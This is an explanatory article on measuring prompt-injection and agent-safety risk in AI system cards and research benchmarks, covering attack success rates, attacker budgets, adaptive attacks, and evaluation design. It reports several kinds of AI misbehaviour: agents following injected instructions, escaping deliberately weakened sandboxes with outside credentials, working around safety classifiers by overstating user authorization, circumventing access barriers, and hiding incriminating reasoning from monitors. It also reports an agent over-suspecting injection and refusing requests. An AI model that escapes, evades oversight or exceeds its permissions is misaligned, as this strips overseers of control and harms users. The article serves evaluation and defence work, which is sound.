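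Another result in the same card is relevant to prompt injection, although OpenAI classifies it under communication between agents. An agent with a browsing task has no internet connection but can reach a simulated message board. The board contains messages urging the agent to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information or approving illicit access. The agents found the board in nearly every run, as the designers intended. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions.

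This is effectively a test of indirect prompt injection. If the 96.23% belongs to Sol, the same model failed less than 4% of the time on one test and more than half the time on the other. OpenAI designed and repeatedly revised the message board to draw out the behaviour, so the 52% doesn't estimate how often it would happen in ordinary browsing. It does show that a model can do well on average against one set of attacks and still have a serious weakness elsewhere.

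### Harmful requests from the user

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 sold to vetted customers without its extra cybersecurity and biology safeguards, on 112 malicious computer-use tasks. It refused 96 of them (85.71%), while Opus 5 refused 93.75%. A 95% confidence interval for the Mythos 5.1 rate runs from about 78% to 91%, so the decline from Opus 5, which Anthropic reports plainly, is probably more than noise. The test counted only refusals, so it doesn't measure how many of the other 16 tasks the agent could have completed or how much damage they would have done.

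A similar test for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has 61 malicious requests and 61 that are harmless or have legitimate uses, each run 10 times. Opus 5, which refused most often in the desktop test, had the lowest refusal rate of the four models in the table (83.6%) and helped most often with permitted work (99.7%).

Refusals fell further with Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1. In the model's card, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 helped with permitted security tasks at the highest rate of any model it evaluated and refused malicious requests at the lowest. In October, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) gave a desktop refusal rate of about 82.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5, up from 58.9% for the previous Haiku. That was higher than the rates for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, so if the tasks were the same,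 Opus 5.5's refusal rate was at least 11 percentage points below that of Opus 5 in July. Resistance to prompt injection did not fall with refusals. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its card, though Anthropic does not present it as better than earlier models in every respect.

OpenAI now reports *safe completion* instead of a refusal rate. This measures whether the model's response and actions stay within policy. For example, if a user asks for a list of local competitors and their employees' home addresses, an agent that lists the companies but omits the addresses would pass. A tester counting refusals would have to decide whether to count this partial refusal. For agents, OpenAI draws the test cases from difficult examples in real use and judges both the agent's actions and its final message. It found Astra better than its predecessor at recognizing harmful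 requests and avoiding harmful actions. Safe completion is the better measure for agents because an agent might announce a refusal after it has already taken the harmful action. But it depends more on OpenAI's policy and grader, so outsiders will find it harder to reproduce.

### Harm without an attacker

In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, the agent handles email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. OpenAI measures the share of runs with a "misaligned outcome", such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak.

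It ran every model with and without a *confirmation policy*, a set of written instructions telling the agent when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. Users get the policy by default.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
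| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakening security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without the policy, Astra went wrong less than a fifth as often as Sol. With it, the ratio is closer to two fifths, which is the comparison that matters to users. The policy more than halved Sol's rate but barely changed Astra's, probably because training had already taught Astra much of what the policy requires. Astra's rate of data leaks stayed at around 4.5%. With the policy on, GPT-5.6 Terra, another model in the older family, had almost the same rate of leaks (4.6%) and a similar rate of unauthorized transactions (4.6% against Astra's 4.3%). Astra's remaining advantage over Terra is mainly in messages to outsiders.

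The rates for single outcomes must have different denominators from the overall rate, because the rate for unauthorized transactions was 38.0% while only 18.8% of all runs had any bad outcome. Presumably OpenAI calculated each rate over the tasks in which that outcome was possible. It gives no task counts, so a reader can't tell whether Astra's 0.0% for destructive action comes from 30 runs or 3,000.

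In the workplace test, even Sol almost never circumvented a restriction (0.4% without the policy). Another OpenAI test begins just after the agent has met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, and measures whether the agent looks for a way around it. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, both at maximum reasoning effort. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and the two tests may define circumvention differently. But much of the gap probably comes from the starting point, because agents that seldom meet a barrier have few chances to circumvent one, and every run of the second test starts at a barrier.

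Anthropic has a harsher test of the same tendency. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment meant to contain the agent. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. In most of these scenarios the agent could solve the task only by escaping, so the test mainly measures whether an agent will accept failure. OpenAI's workplace tasks all have a safe solution, so Astra's 3.0% measures whether an agent can succeed carefully and isn't directly comparable with Mythos 5.2's 3.1%.

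Neither figure predicts how often things go wrong in daily use. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These were less than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. That rate comes from ordinary work, most of which gives the model no reason to bypass safeguards, and it counts only the cases that monitoring caught.

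Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5.2 and its general-release counterpart, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both voiced suspicion that they were under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic acknowledges makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The fall from 21% to 3.1% could reflect better training, better recognition of tests, or both. Evaluation awareness may matter less for hidden instructions, because an agent should be suspicious of possible traps on web pages.

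### Product figures and the developer interface

Many people use Claude or GPT models through software that another company sells under its own brand and connects to the model through the developer interface (API). Figures that Anthropic or OpenAI measured with the safeguards in their own products do not apply to that software.

In Anthropic's browser test, no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios against Claude Cowork with auto mode on, for which Anthropic supplies the model, the harness, the probes and the action classifier. An accounting company that builds an agent on Opus 5 to read suppliers' emails and enter their invoices might cite this result in its sales material, but its agent has only the model and the company's own harness. Unless the company builds or buys an equivalent to the action classifier, the agent lacks the second layer of protection, which checks outgoing actions.

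The run without safeguards, in which attacks succeeded in 7 of the 110 scenarios, is a better starting point. But it doesn't measure the accounting company's own agent either, because the company's harness may pass the model raw text that Cowork would present differently, or give it a payment tool that Cowork lacks. The company may also use cheaper settings. In the computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with extended reasoning on and 3.57% with it off, about twenty times as often. A company that turned reasoning off to save money might never learn that it had also changed its product's security.

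Each of Anthropic's own apps has a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt for claude.ai, its chat service, made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. The 112-task test has no production safeguards, so its refusal rates are closer to what an outside programmer gets than the zeros from the browser tests are. Help Net Security notes that most tests of Haiku 5.5 also left out production safeguards, and that Anthropic advises programmers who use the API to add their own.

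The same applies to OpenAI's confirmation policy, which reaches the deployed agent as written instructions. If a programmer left it out, the results to expect would be those in the first column of the workplace table instead of the second for Sol, and the third instead of the fourth for Astra. The omission would more than double Sol's rate of bad outcomes but make little difference overall for Astra, because more of Astra's caution is in the model itself. Safety that comes from training stays with the model when it runs in someone else's software, which is a good reason to prefer it to an outside filter. Filters usually don't carry over, though they are quicker to update when a new attack appears.

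An API customer could also be safer than the product's users. If the accounting company let its agent enter invoices but not send email or pay anyone, a successful injection could do much less harm. Neither developer's figure would reflect that, so the company would have to run its own test to measure its own risk.

### What the companies disclose

The September cards from Anthropic and OpenAI differ a good deal in what an outsider can do with them.

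| Test | Size | Unit | Safeguards | Result for the September flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, browser injection | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Attempts and scenarios | Off; probes and action classifier | 2.64% off, 0% on |
| Anthropic, computer-use injection | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Attempts and scenarios | Off; probes | 0.07% off, 0.07% on |
| Anthropic, harmful computer use | 112 tasks | Tasks refused | Off | 85.71% refused |
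| OpenAI, indirect injection | Not stated | Queries resisted | Not stated | 99.79% resisted |
| OpenAI, workplace harm | Not stated | Runs with a bad outcome | Without and with confirmation policy | 3.4% without, 3.0% with |

Anthropic discloses much more than OpenAI about prompt injection. It separates browser, desktop and coding results, and it gives both units and the number of attempts. OpenAI reports a single average for indirect injection, so good results elsewhere could hide a weakness on the desktop. On unprompted harm, OpenAI's table is more useful for office work because it separates purchases from leaks and deletions and shows what the confirmation policy adds.

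Both companies could easily improve their statistical reporting. Anthropic highlights the best and second-best scores in its injection tables, while warning that the ranking ignores the margin of error. This is odd in a test where two successful attacks in 2,800 attempts rank above five. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests but not for the workplace outcomes.

Google has explained how its synthetic web for testing Chrome's agent works, in more detail than either card gives about its own test environments. This detail helps outsiders judge whether the tests are realistic, which they can't do from a success rate alone.

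It also matters whether a model could have trained on its test. Anthropic says that its 110 browser scenarios never appear in training. After Astra had finished training, OpenAI built the access-barrier test and a test of whether the model tries to evade an automatic reviewer that has just blocked one of its actions (Sol tried in 5% of runs and Astra in none). OpenAI does not say that it built the workplace tasks after training. Because it trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, it matters how closely that training resembled those tasks.

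Anthropic and OpenAI both report unfavorable results, but of different kinds. Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 refused fewer harmful desktop tasks than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 was less robust than Sonnet 5 in the browser when safeguards were off. In OpenAI's agent tests, Astra did better than Sol on nearly every measure, and the main decline OpenAI reports is in monitorability. Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. This affects agent safety indirectly, because a monitor that reads the reasoning may miss a harmful plan.

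Inferring a trend from older system cards is risky, even within one company. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it originally released, and that graders, policies and test sets change between cards. Anthropic attaches similar notes to several of its tables.

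## How scenario design changes the measured rate

### One model in four system cards

Between February and June 2026, several Anthropic system cards reported browser injection results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with three different attack success rates: about 1.3%, 55% and 51%. All three are correct. They differ because Anthropic replaced the test twice, and because the 51% is a share of attempts while the other two are shares of scenarios.

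The 1.3% figure comes from the model's own card, published in February. Anthropic tested the model with safeguards off, using the same 389 scenarios and automated attacker as for Opus 4.6. At least one attempt succeeded in 5 scenarios (1.29%), and 0.24% of all attempts succeeded.

That test had become too easy, so Anthropic had professional red-teamers look for new attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in more complex web environments. At least one attack succeeded in 119 of the 148 environments (80.41%). Anthropic then replayed the attacks on Sonnet 4.6, and at least one succeeded in 82 environments (55.41%), according to its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

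The 51% figure is from the May card for Claude Opus 4.8. By then, red-teamers had found another set of attacks, this time against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic built a test of 129 environments from them. On Sonnet 4.6, 50.7% of individual attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 76.0% of scenarios.

| Card (2026) | Source of the attacks | Scenarios | Scenarios broken, safeguards off | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards off | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
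|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, February | Automated attacker | 389 | 1.29% | 0.24% | 0.51% |
| Mythos Preview, April | Red-teamers, against Opus 4.6 | 148 | 55.41% | Not given | 4.05% |
| Opus 4.8, May | Red-teamers, against Opus 4.7 | 129 | 76.0% | 50.7% | 46.5% |
| Sonnet 5, June | Apparently the May set | 129 | 76.0% | 50.7% | 5.4% |

Every run in the table used extended reasoning except the February run with safeguards on.

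Counted by scenario, the measured rate rose with each publication, from 1.29% to 55.41% to 76.0%. Chance can't explain the first increase, because the exact 95% confidence interval for 5 of 389 scenarios is about 0.4% to 3%. The rate appears to level off if the three results are given as 1.3%, 55% and 51%, but the 51% isn't counted by scenario.

Between February and April, Anthropic changed both the environments and the attacks, so the cards don't show how much each contributed to the increase in the rate. The attacks probably contributed more. In its Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic expected lower rates in real use, partly because real scenarios are more complex than its computer-use tests. If complexity does lower the rate, the new attacks raised it by more than the total increase.

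Anthropic's way of renewing the test also affects the measured rate. It builds each new set from attacks that beat a recent model, so the rate starts high by design. How well the attacks transfer to other models is hard to predict. The May attacks succeeded more often against Sonnet 4.6 (50.7% of attempts) than against Opus 4.7 (40.0%), the model the red-teamers had targeted. Mythos Preview failed in 1 of 148 environments in April and 18 of 129 in May. Sonnet 4.6 failed in 82 times as many environments as Mythos Preview in April and about five times as many in May, so the two tests favour Mythos Preview by very different margins.

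The last two rows of the table can be compared more directly because Anthropic reported the same figures for the unprotected model in May and June. The fall from 46.5% to 5.4% with safeguards on therefore almost certainly comes from the newer safeguards.

### The same models in a browser and in a coding tool

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports that a model can also get opposite results in two kinds of software. Saban, who works at the AI evaluation company Patronus AI, built eight simulated websites, including a staff portal, a bank and a shop, with 24 multi-step tasks. The 56 handwritten attack templates used hidden text, pop-ups, false notices and altered page elements.

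Of the study's 793 browser runs, 564 gave two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, a short reading task. About 6.5% of the attacks in those runs succeeded, nearly all by telling the agent that its task was already complete, so that it stopped early. On the longer tasks, Saban reports no successful attacks in 140 runs with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Some of these attacks imitated techniques that had produced high success rates in earlier research. In one experiment, Saban varied Sonnet 4.6's system prompt, and no attack worked even when the prompt told the agent to follow any instructions on the page. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model itself and doesn't depend on a protective prompt.

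The results for coding were very different. Coding agents can start a session by loading *skill files*, which contain instructions and short scripts. Saban gave the agents ordinary programming requests and a malicious skill file. The best attack, which hid a harmful step in a long checklist of routine ones, succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in all 40 runs. Another succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 79 of 100 runs.

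The averages were lower, at 33.3% over three attacks on Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% over six on GPT-5.4. On Sonnet 4.6, one attack always worked and the other two failed in all 80 of their runs. One of those two was the attack that worked best against GPT-5.4. A tester who had tried only that attack would have reported 0% for Sonnet 4.6 in coding as well.

Saban's explanation is that developers have trained their models heavily against injections in web pages, because researchers test for those most, but that this training hasn't carried over to skill files. The paper attributes the high rates in earlier browser research to automatically optimized wording, which handwritten imitations don't reproduce.

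The browser result is weaker evidence than one would expect from 793 runs. The experiments add up to about 82 runs for Sonnet 4.6 and 58 for GPT-5.4, which give exact upper bounds of roughly 4.4% and 6.2%, compared with Saban's 2.6% for the pooled 140 runs. Those 140 also appear to include four runs with no attack. The bounds assume independent runs, but the runs may not be independent because two of the four experiments with the newer models had only two usable tasks each.

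Saban also excluded a banking task because the stored correct balance no longer matched the page. In that task, each model had stopped early after reading a false notice that the work was done. The mismatch is a good reason to distrust the task-completion score, but it has little to do with whether the agent obeyed the notice. With the task included, the result is 2 of 158. Saban discloses both versions and warns against citing the benchmark as evidence that deployed agents are safe.

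The browser and coding results are hard to compare because the attacks, tasks and checker changed along with the surface, meaning the kind of software in which the agent meets the attack. Saban describes the surface as the only change. An agent also has better reason to trust a skill file, which exists to be followed, than a web page, which is mostly there to be read. Saban replies that in both cases an innocent user has brought in a stranger's text, and rightly adds that any deeper difference strengthens the case for reporting each surface separately. As an employee of an evaluation company, Saban has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but released the tasks, attacks and logs, so others can check the work.

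Anthropic's figures for Sonnet 4.6 don't fit well with the explanation that training protected the browser and neglected coding. In February, its coding test found no successful attacks on the model with extended reasoning on, even after 200 attempts per scenario. In May, a stronger attacker succeeded in 90% of 40 coding scenarios. The browser rate also rose from almost zero to a large majority of scenarios, when it should have stayed low if training had protected that surface. Interpreting a rate requires knowing which surface was tested, but for this model the attacks seem to have mattered at least as much.

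### Attacks that never arrive

An agent can't follow instructions that it never sees. If the email containing the injected instructions is the fortieth message in an inbox and the agent reads only twenty, the attack fails without testing whether the agent would follow them. In its February and May browser tests, Anthropic counted only the injections that the model viewed. In June it reported that it had selected environments where the model always views them.

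If a tester leaves out attacks that an agent never saw, different models may face slightly different tests. For example, the May card reports 74.2% of scenarios for Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning. No whole number of successes out of 129 gives that figure, but 95 out of 128 does, so the model probably never saw the attack in one environment. The effect is tiny here, but it would be larger for an agent that often failed to reach the attack.

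A faulty harness can fail to deliver almost all of a test's attacks. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, examined a benchmark for agents that use email, files and databases through software tools. The harness recognized only four exact labels for where to insert an attack. If a scenario used any other label, the harness omitted the attack without an error message and still counted the run as a trial. This happened to 39 of the 43 attacks.

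The benchmark had reported a rate of 62.8% for one open model, although missing attacks should push the rate towards zero. Its checker inflated the rate by counting a success whenever the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted it to use, whatever the agent did with it. If the building firm's owner asked the agent to email the summary to a foreman, a checker of this kind would record that email as theft of the invoices.

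Shaw measured this second fault by scoring the same 258 recorded attack runs in two ways. The success rate was 21.7% when the checker tested only which tool the agent had used, and 1.2% when it also tested the contents of the action, such as the recipient's address.

After Shaw repaired the harness, the open model's rate fell from 62.8% to 0%. The model reached the hidden instructions in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed them. Because Shaw made several repairs at once, the result doesn't show how much each one contributed. Shaw also doesn't treat the zero as proof of robustness, because the attacks were a fixed list and no successes in 41 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8.6%. The agents had no browser, but a browser test could easily have the same faults.

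Shaw found another error by looking at an implausible result, in which agents with no defence often appeared to block legitimate work. The tasks referred to files that didn't exist in the test environment, so the agents failed and the harness attributed these failures to the defence. Running every test once without a defence and once without an attack would catch many faults of this kind.

### Partial success and incapable agents

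The measured rate also depends on how far an attack must get before testers count it. An agent might open the attacker's page and then stop, or look for the invoices but fail to attach them. For WASP, a 2025 benchmark of web agents, Saban cites a rate of 58.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the agent only had to take an intermediate step towards the attacker's goal. When the attack had to reach its goal, the rates for all the agents in the benchmark were between 0% and 17%.

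Saban's own work includes a similar case. In an extra experiment, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 worked on pages from VPI-Bench, a benchmark that puts attacks in pop-ups, chat messages and emails visible on the screen. Saban counted any clear move towards the attacker's goal, which occurred in 6 of the 50 runs. The same models had scored 0 of 140 on the handwritten attacks. Five of the six were among the 20 runs with malicious emails or chat messages, and one was among the 30 runs with pop-ups.

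The agent did not type a password or other secret in any of the 50 runs, and it submitted the attacker's form in only one. In most of the runs where the agent obeyed the attacker, it tried to reach a real file-sharing or email site and met a login page. If only completed attacks count, the rate therefore falls from 12% to at most 2%. But a real attacker could use a page that needs no login, so the lower rate partly reflects where the testers' attack sent the agent.

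Like CAISI's scoring, the stricter rule also gives a better safety score to an agent that tries to carry out an attack but isn't capable enough to finish it. RedTeamCUA, a benchmark that combines websites with a desktop computer, measured attack success rates of 42.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60% for the later Claude 4.5 Sonnet, according to Saban. If both figures come from the same scenarios, the newer model may have been easier to fool, or it may have been better at finishing the attacker's task once it started. A tester can separate these explanations by reporting how often the agent starts on the attacker's task, how often it finishes, and how often it completes the user's task when there is no attack.

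An attack success rate of zero can be weaker evidence of resistance when the agent also fails to complete the user's task. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted all 20 of Saban's attacks but completed the user's task in only one of those runs. GPT-5.4 resisted ten attacks during an email task that it never completed. Counting only runs with a completed task leaves 28 of the 40 runs that imitated published attacks and raises the upper bound on the attack success rate to about 12%.

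An agent that cannot do a task can also appear vulnerable to attack. GPT-4o completed none of Saban's longer tasks even without an attack, because it kept clicking the same spot. One of its six attacked runs counted as a success for the attacker because the agent stopped after a false notice that the task was complete, though it would have failed the task anyway.

For the coding tests, Saban had a language model check the runs and told it to count only completed harm. Saban then labelled a small sample of the runs by hand and agreed with the model at least 90% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about borderline cases where an attack was partly completed, such as when the agent had saved a harmful script but not run it. A saved script does no harm during the test, but it might on a real computer if someone ran it later.

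### Settings and substitute models

Even a well-designed scenario gives a misleading result if the tester runs it with the wrong settings. Gray Swan's mislabelling of the extended-reasoning setting hid some large differences. In the corrected results from Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, turning reasoning off in the harder coding test raised the share of successful attempts against Sonnet 5 from 19.47% to 40.30%, but lowered it against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 84.94%.

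In the May browser test, attempts also succeeded more often for Opus 4.8 with reasoning on (31.5%) than with it off (17.8%). Because the effect differs between models and tests, readers can't correct a mislabelled figure with a standard adjustment, so someone has to run the test again.

The Fable 5.1 card also shows that the model named in a table may not be the one that answered. Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5.1 for dangerous cybersecurity and biology content and sends flagged requests to an older model, usually Opus 4.8. It included these handovers in its injection tests because customers experience them too.

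In the easier of the two coding tests, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses recorded for Fable 5.1, so the published rate of 9.26% mostly measures Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the harder test, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests and accounted for every successful attack, with none in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

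In the browser test, only 16% of attempts involved a handover, but these included 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The attack success rate was therefore about 12% with a handover and 0.9% without one, compared with the published overall rate of 2.64%.

The screening system chose which requests to hand over, so the attacks left for Fable 5.1 may have been easier to resist, and its results don't show that it is almost immune. Handovers also don't always raise the attack success rate. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the older model answered 23% of the time, and attacks succeeded about equally often with and without a handover (0.06% and 0.07%). Someone deciding whether to use the product needs the combined rate, because that is the risk they would face, but comparing the models requires the two separate rates. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both.

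### Realism and evaluation awareness

While building its synthetic web for Chrome's agent, Google found that the model can recognize a test by more than an artificial web address. Agents often detected sites that seemed static or half-finished, so Google has AI agents build each site. One writes a specification, another writes the code, and others click through the site and report faults until it works.

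Serving false pages under real addresses was also difficult because Chrome blocks this kind of interception to protect its users. Google solved this by making the test browser trust certificates issued by the test system. Control over every page also lets testers plant instructions in images, visible text or labels meant for screen readers at any point in a task.

Many tests are much less realistic. Some of Saban's attacks used addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing. This is responsible because no real site can receive the data. But if an artificial address can alert Chrome's agent, one of these might have alerted Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which could explain some of Saban's zeros.

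Developers have measured evaluation awareness mainly in tests of other behaviour. Anthropic found that this awareness moderately affected Opus 4.6, chiefly how readily it cooperated with misuse. Opus 4.8 consistently rated records of real work inside Anthropic as more realistic than most of the company's tests. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, its behaviour changed only moderately. Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 6% of runs of Anthropic's most realistic evaluation of misuse and misalignment, and Anthropic called its awareness "concerningly high".

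None of these figures measures how much a model's awareness of being tested changes the success rate of hidden instructions. Google could easily measure this on its synthetic web by running the same attacks on the same pages, once under the real addresses and once under obviously artificial ones, and comparing the rates.

The question matters most for Sonnet 5, which combined high awareness of being tested with very strong results in the browser. In the June test, 0.93% of attack attempts succeeded against it without safeguards, compared with 29.7% for the more capable Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff, who used Sonnet 5 in their own work before release, complained that it was too quick to suspect prompt injection. This suggests that it did not resist attacks only because it recognized the test, and that at least some of its caution carries over to real use. An agent that sees attacks in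 harmless pages will also sometimes refuse to do what its user asked.

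## How the attacker's budget changes the measured rate

Giving the attacker a larger budget can greatly change the measured attack success rate, even when every scenario stays the same. The budget consists of the number of *attempts*, the computing power and time used for *optimization*, *human skill*, *knowledge* of the target and its defences, and *feedback* on what each attempt achieved. These parts depend on one another. For example, feedback is useless if the attacker has only one attempt, and 200 attempts add little if the attacker keeps making the same mistake. Few experiments vary one part and hold the rest fixed, so most published results show the effect of several at once.

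### Two versions of Shade

Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, shows how much optimization can matter. According to Anthropic, it combines search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and insights from human testers. For the coding test, Gray Swan trains it on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later built a stronger version by training it longer on a more diverse set of attacks. The Fable 5.1 card gives results for both versions. The figures below are for models with extended reasoning on and no injection safeguards.

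| Model | Successful attempts, older Shade | Successful attempts, newer Shade | Scenarios broken, older Shade | Scenarios broken, newer Shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 27 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 31 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 7 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

The per-attempt rate on Opus 5 rose about 34-fold, although the scenarios and the number of attempts stayed the same. The per-scenario rate changed much less, because 200 attempts had already been enough for a weak attacker to break most of the scenarios. The attacker's extra training mainly turned occasional successes into nearly certain ones, which matters most to someone who gets only one chance at each victim.

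Opus 5 also looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5 against the older attacker, but did slightly worse than Fable 5 against the newer one. Handovers to Opus 4.8 complicate the figures for both models, so the attacker may not explain the whole reversal. Sonnet 5 gives a cleaner comparison because none of its requests went to another model in the older test. It remained the most robust of the four models, but the attacker's success rate against it rose from a seemingly negligible level to roughly one in five attempts.

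Safeguards can also look more effective against a weak attacker. Anthropic's probes cut the per-attempt rate on Sonnet 5 by about 70% against the older Shade (from 0.3% to 0.09%), but only by about 19% against the newer one (from 19.47% to 15.76%). On Opus 5, the reduction was 85% against the older Shade and 80% against the newer one.

These results are all from coding. On the desktop, Opus 4.6 showed a similar jump when tested against a stronger Shade attacker than the one it had fully resisted. The browser results are harder to compare because Anthropic changed the scenarios along with the attacks.

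Other developers have begun to use Shade. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies an open-weight model, lists a Shade test among its outside evaluations. Comparing results between companies can be misleading if the attacks were developed against only one company's models. A low attack success rate on a rival's model might mean only that attacks developed against Claude work poorly on other models.

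Training for longer doesn't guarantee that an attacker finds more kinds of weakness. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same small open model and the same 560 tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer 33.39%. But when the researchers retrained the model on each attacker's successful attacks, the version trained on PISmith's larger collection usually resisted new attacks less well than the version trained on RL-Hammer's. They think automated attackers tend to find one trick and reword it thousands of times. If so, the attacker with the higher success rate may be the worse guide to what a different attacker would find.

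### More attempts at the same target

The number of attempts is the easiest part of the attacker's budget to vary. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The single-attempt rate alone would therefore understate a persistent attacker's success by a factor of 13. Extrapolating from it as if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed would overstate that success, giving 99% within 100 attempts.

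CAISI had found a smaller increase in its January 2025 experiment, partly because its attacks already worked so often. Its staff chose five harmful tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25. CAISI recommends repeated testing where an attacker could easily try again.

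VentureBeat compared system cards in early 2026 and found that Anthropic had reported how the rate for Opus 4.6 grew between 1 and 200 attempts, while OpenAI and Google had published nothing equivalent for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

### Attacks designed for the target

CAISI's experiment also tested attacks that skilled people wrote for one particular model, the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model worked in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, using software tools instead of a browser. It resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor did, and the strongest of them succeeded only 11% of the time.

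CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then ran a red-teaming exercise in one environment, a simulated office workspace. They developed new attacks using a random selection of its user tasks and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which simulated travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack, although they had not been designed for those environments.

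CAISI's result is more informative about real attackers than the Shade figures are, because CAISI set tasks aside for the final test. Its attackers knew the model but not the exact tasks, and the rate still rose sevenfold. Shade trains on the scenarios it later attacks, so its score may include some memorization of those 40 cases. Anthropic has since retired the model CAISI tested, so the 81% rate is not evidence about current agents, though the method would work equally well on them.

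In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, draw a general argument about testing from this kind of result. A defender has to publish or deploy a defence before anyone attacks it, so the attacker can study it and design an attack around it. The researchers argue that testers should therefore measure a defence against the strongest attacker who does this. Most tests instead replay a fixed list of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attacking program with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence. A defence can pass either kind of test because its designers trained it on similar examples.

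Nasr and colleagues draw on the history of image recognition, where researchers repeatedly published defences against manipulated pictures and others broke them with variants of known attacks. They conclude that testers can only try as hard as possible to break a defence, and that failing to break it never proves it robust.

"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. Its automated attacks repeatedly generate candidates, score how well each one works, and use the best to generate better ones. The researchers chose whichever method seemed most likely to beat each defence and checked by hand that the successes did not exploit faults in the scoring. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

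Two of these defences make the user's request stand out from the surrounding text. The researchers measured attack success rates as low as 1% against them using AgentDojo's standard attacks, but their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against a third defence, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate on the same benchmark rose from 2% with the standard attacks to 96% with the adaptive search.

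These results are very strong evidence against relying on fixed lists. They are weaker evidence about the agents that companies sell, because most of the defences came from academic research and the tests did not include a commercial browser agent. Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much that would cost. They argue that a defence isn't secure in any serious sense if a day's work on a cluster of processors can break it. That is the right standard for someone deciding whether to trust a defence completely, but a company that expects some losses also needs to know the cost, because a defence that makes each attack more expensive may put off criminals who have easier targets.

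### Knowledge of the defence and feedback

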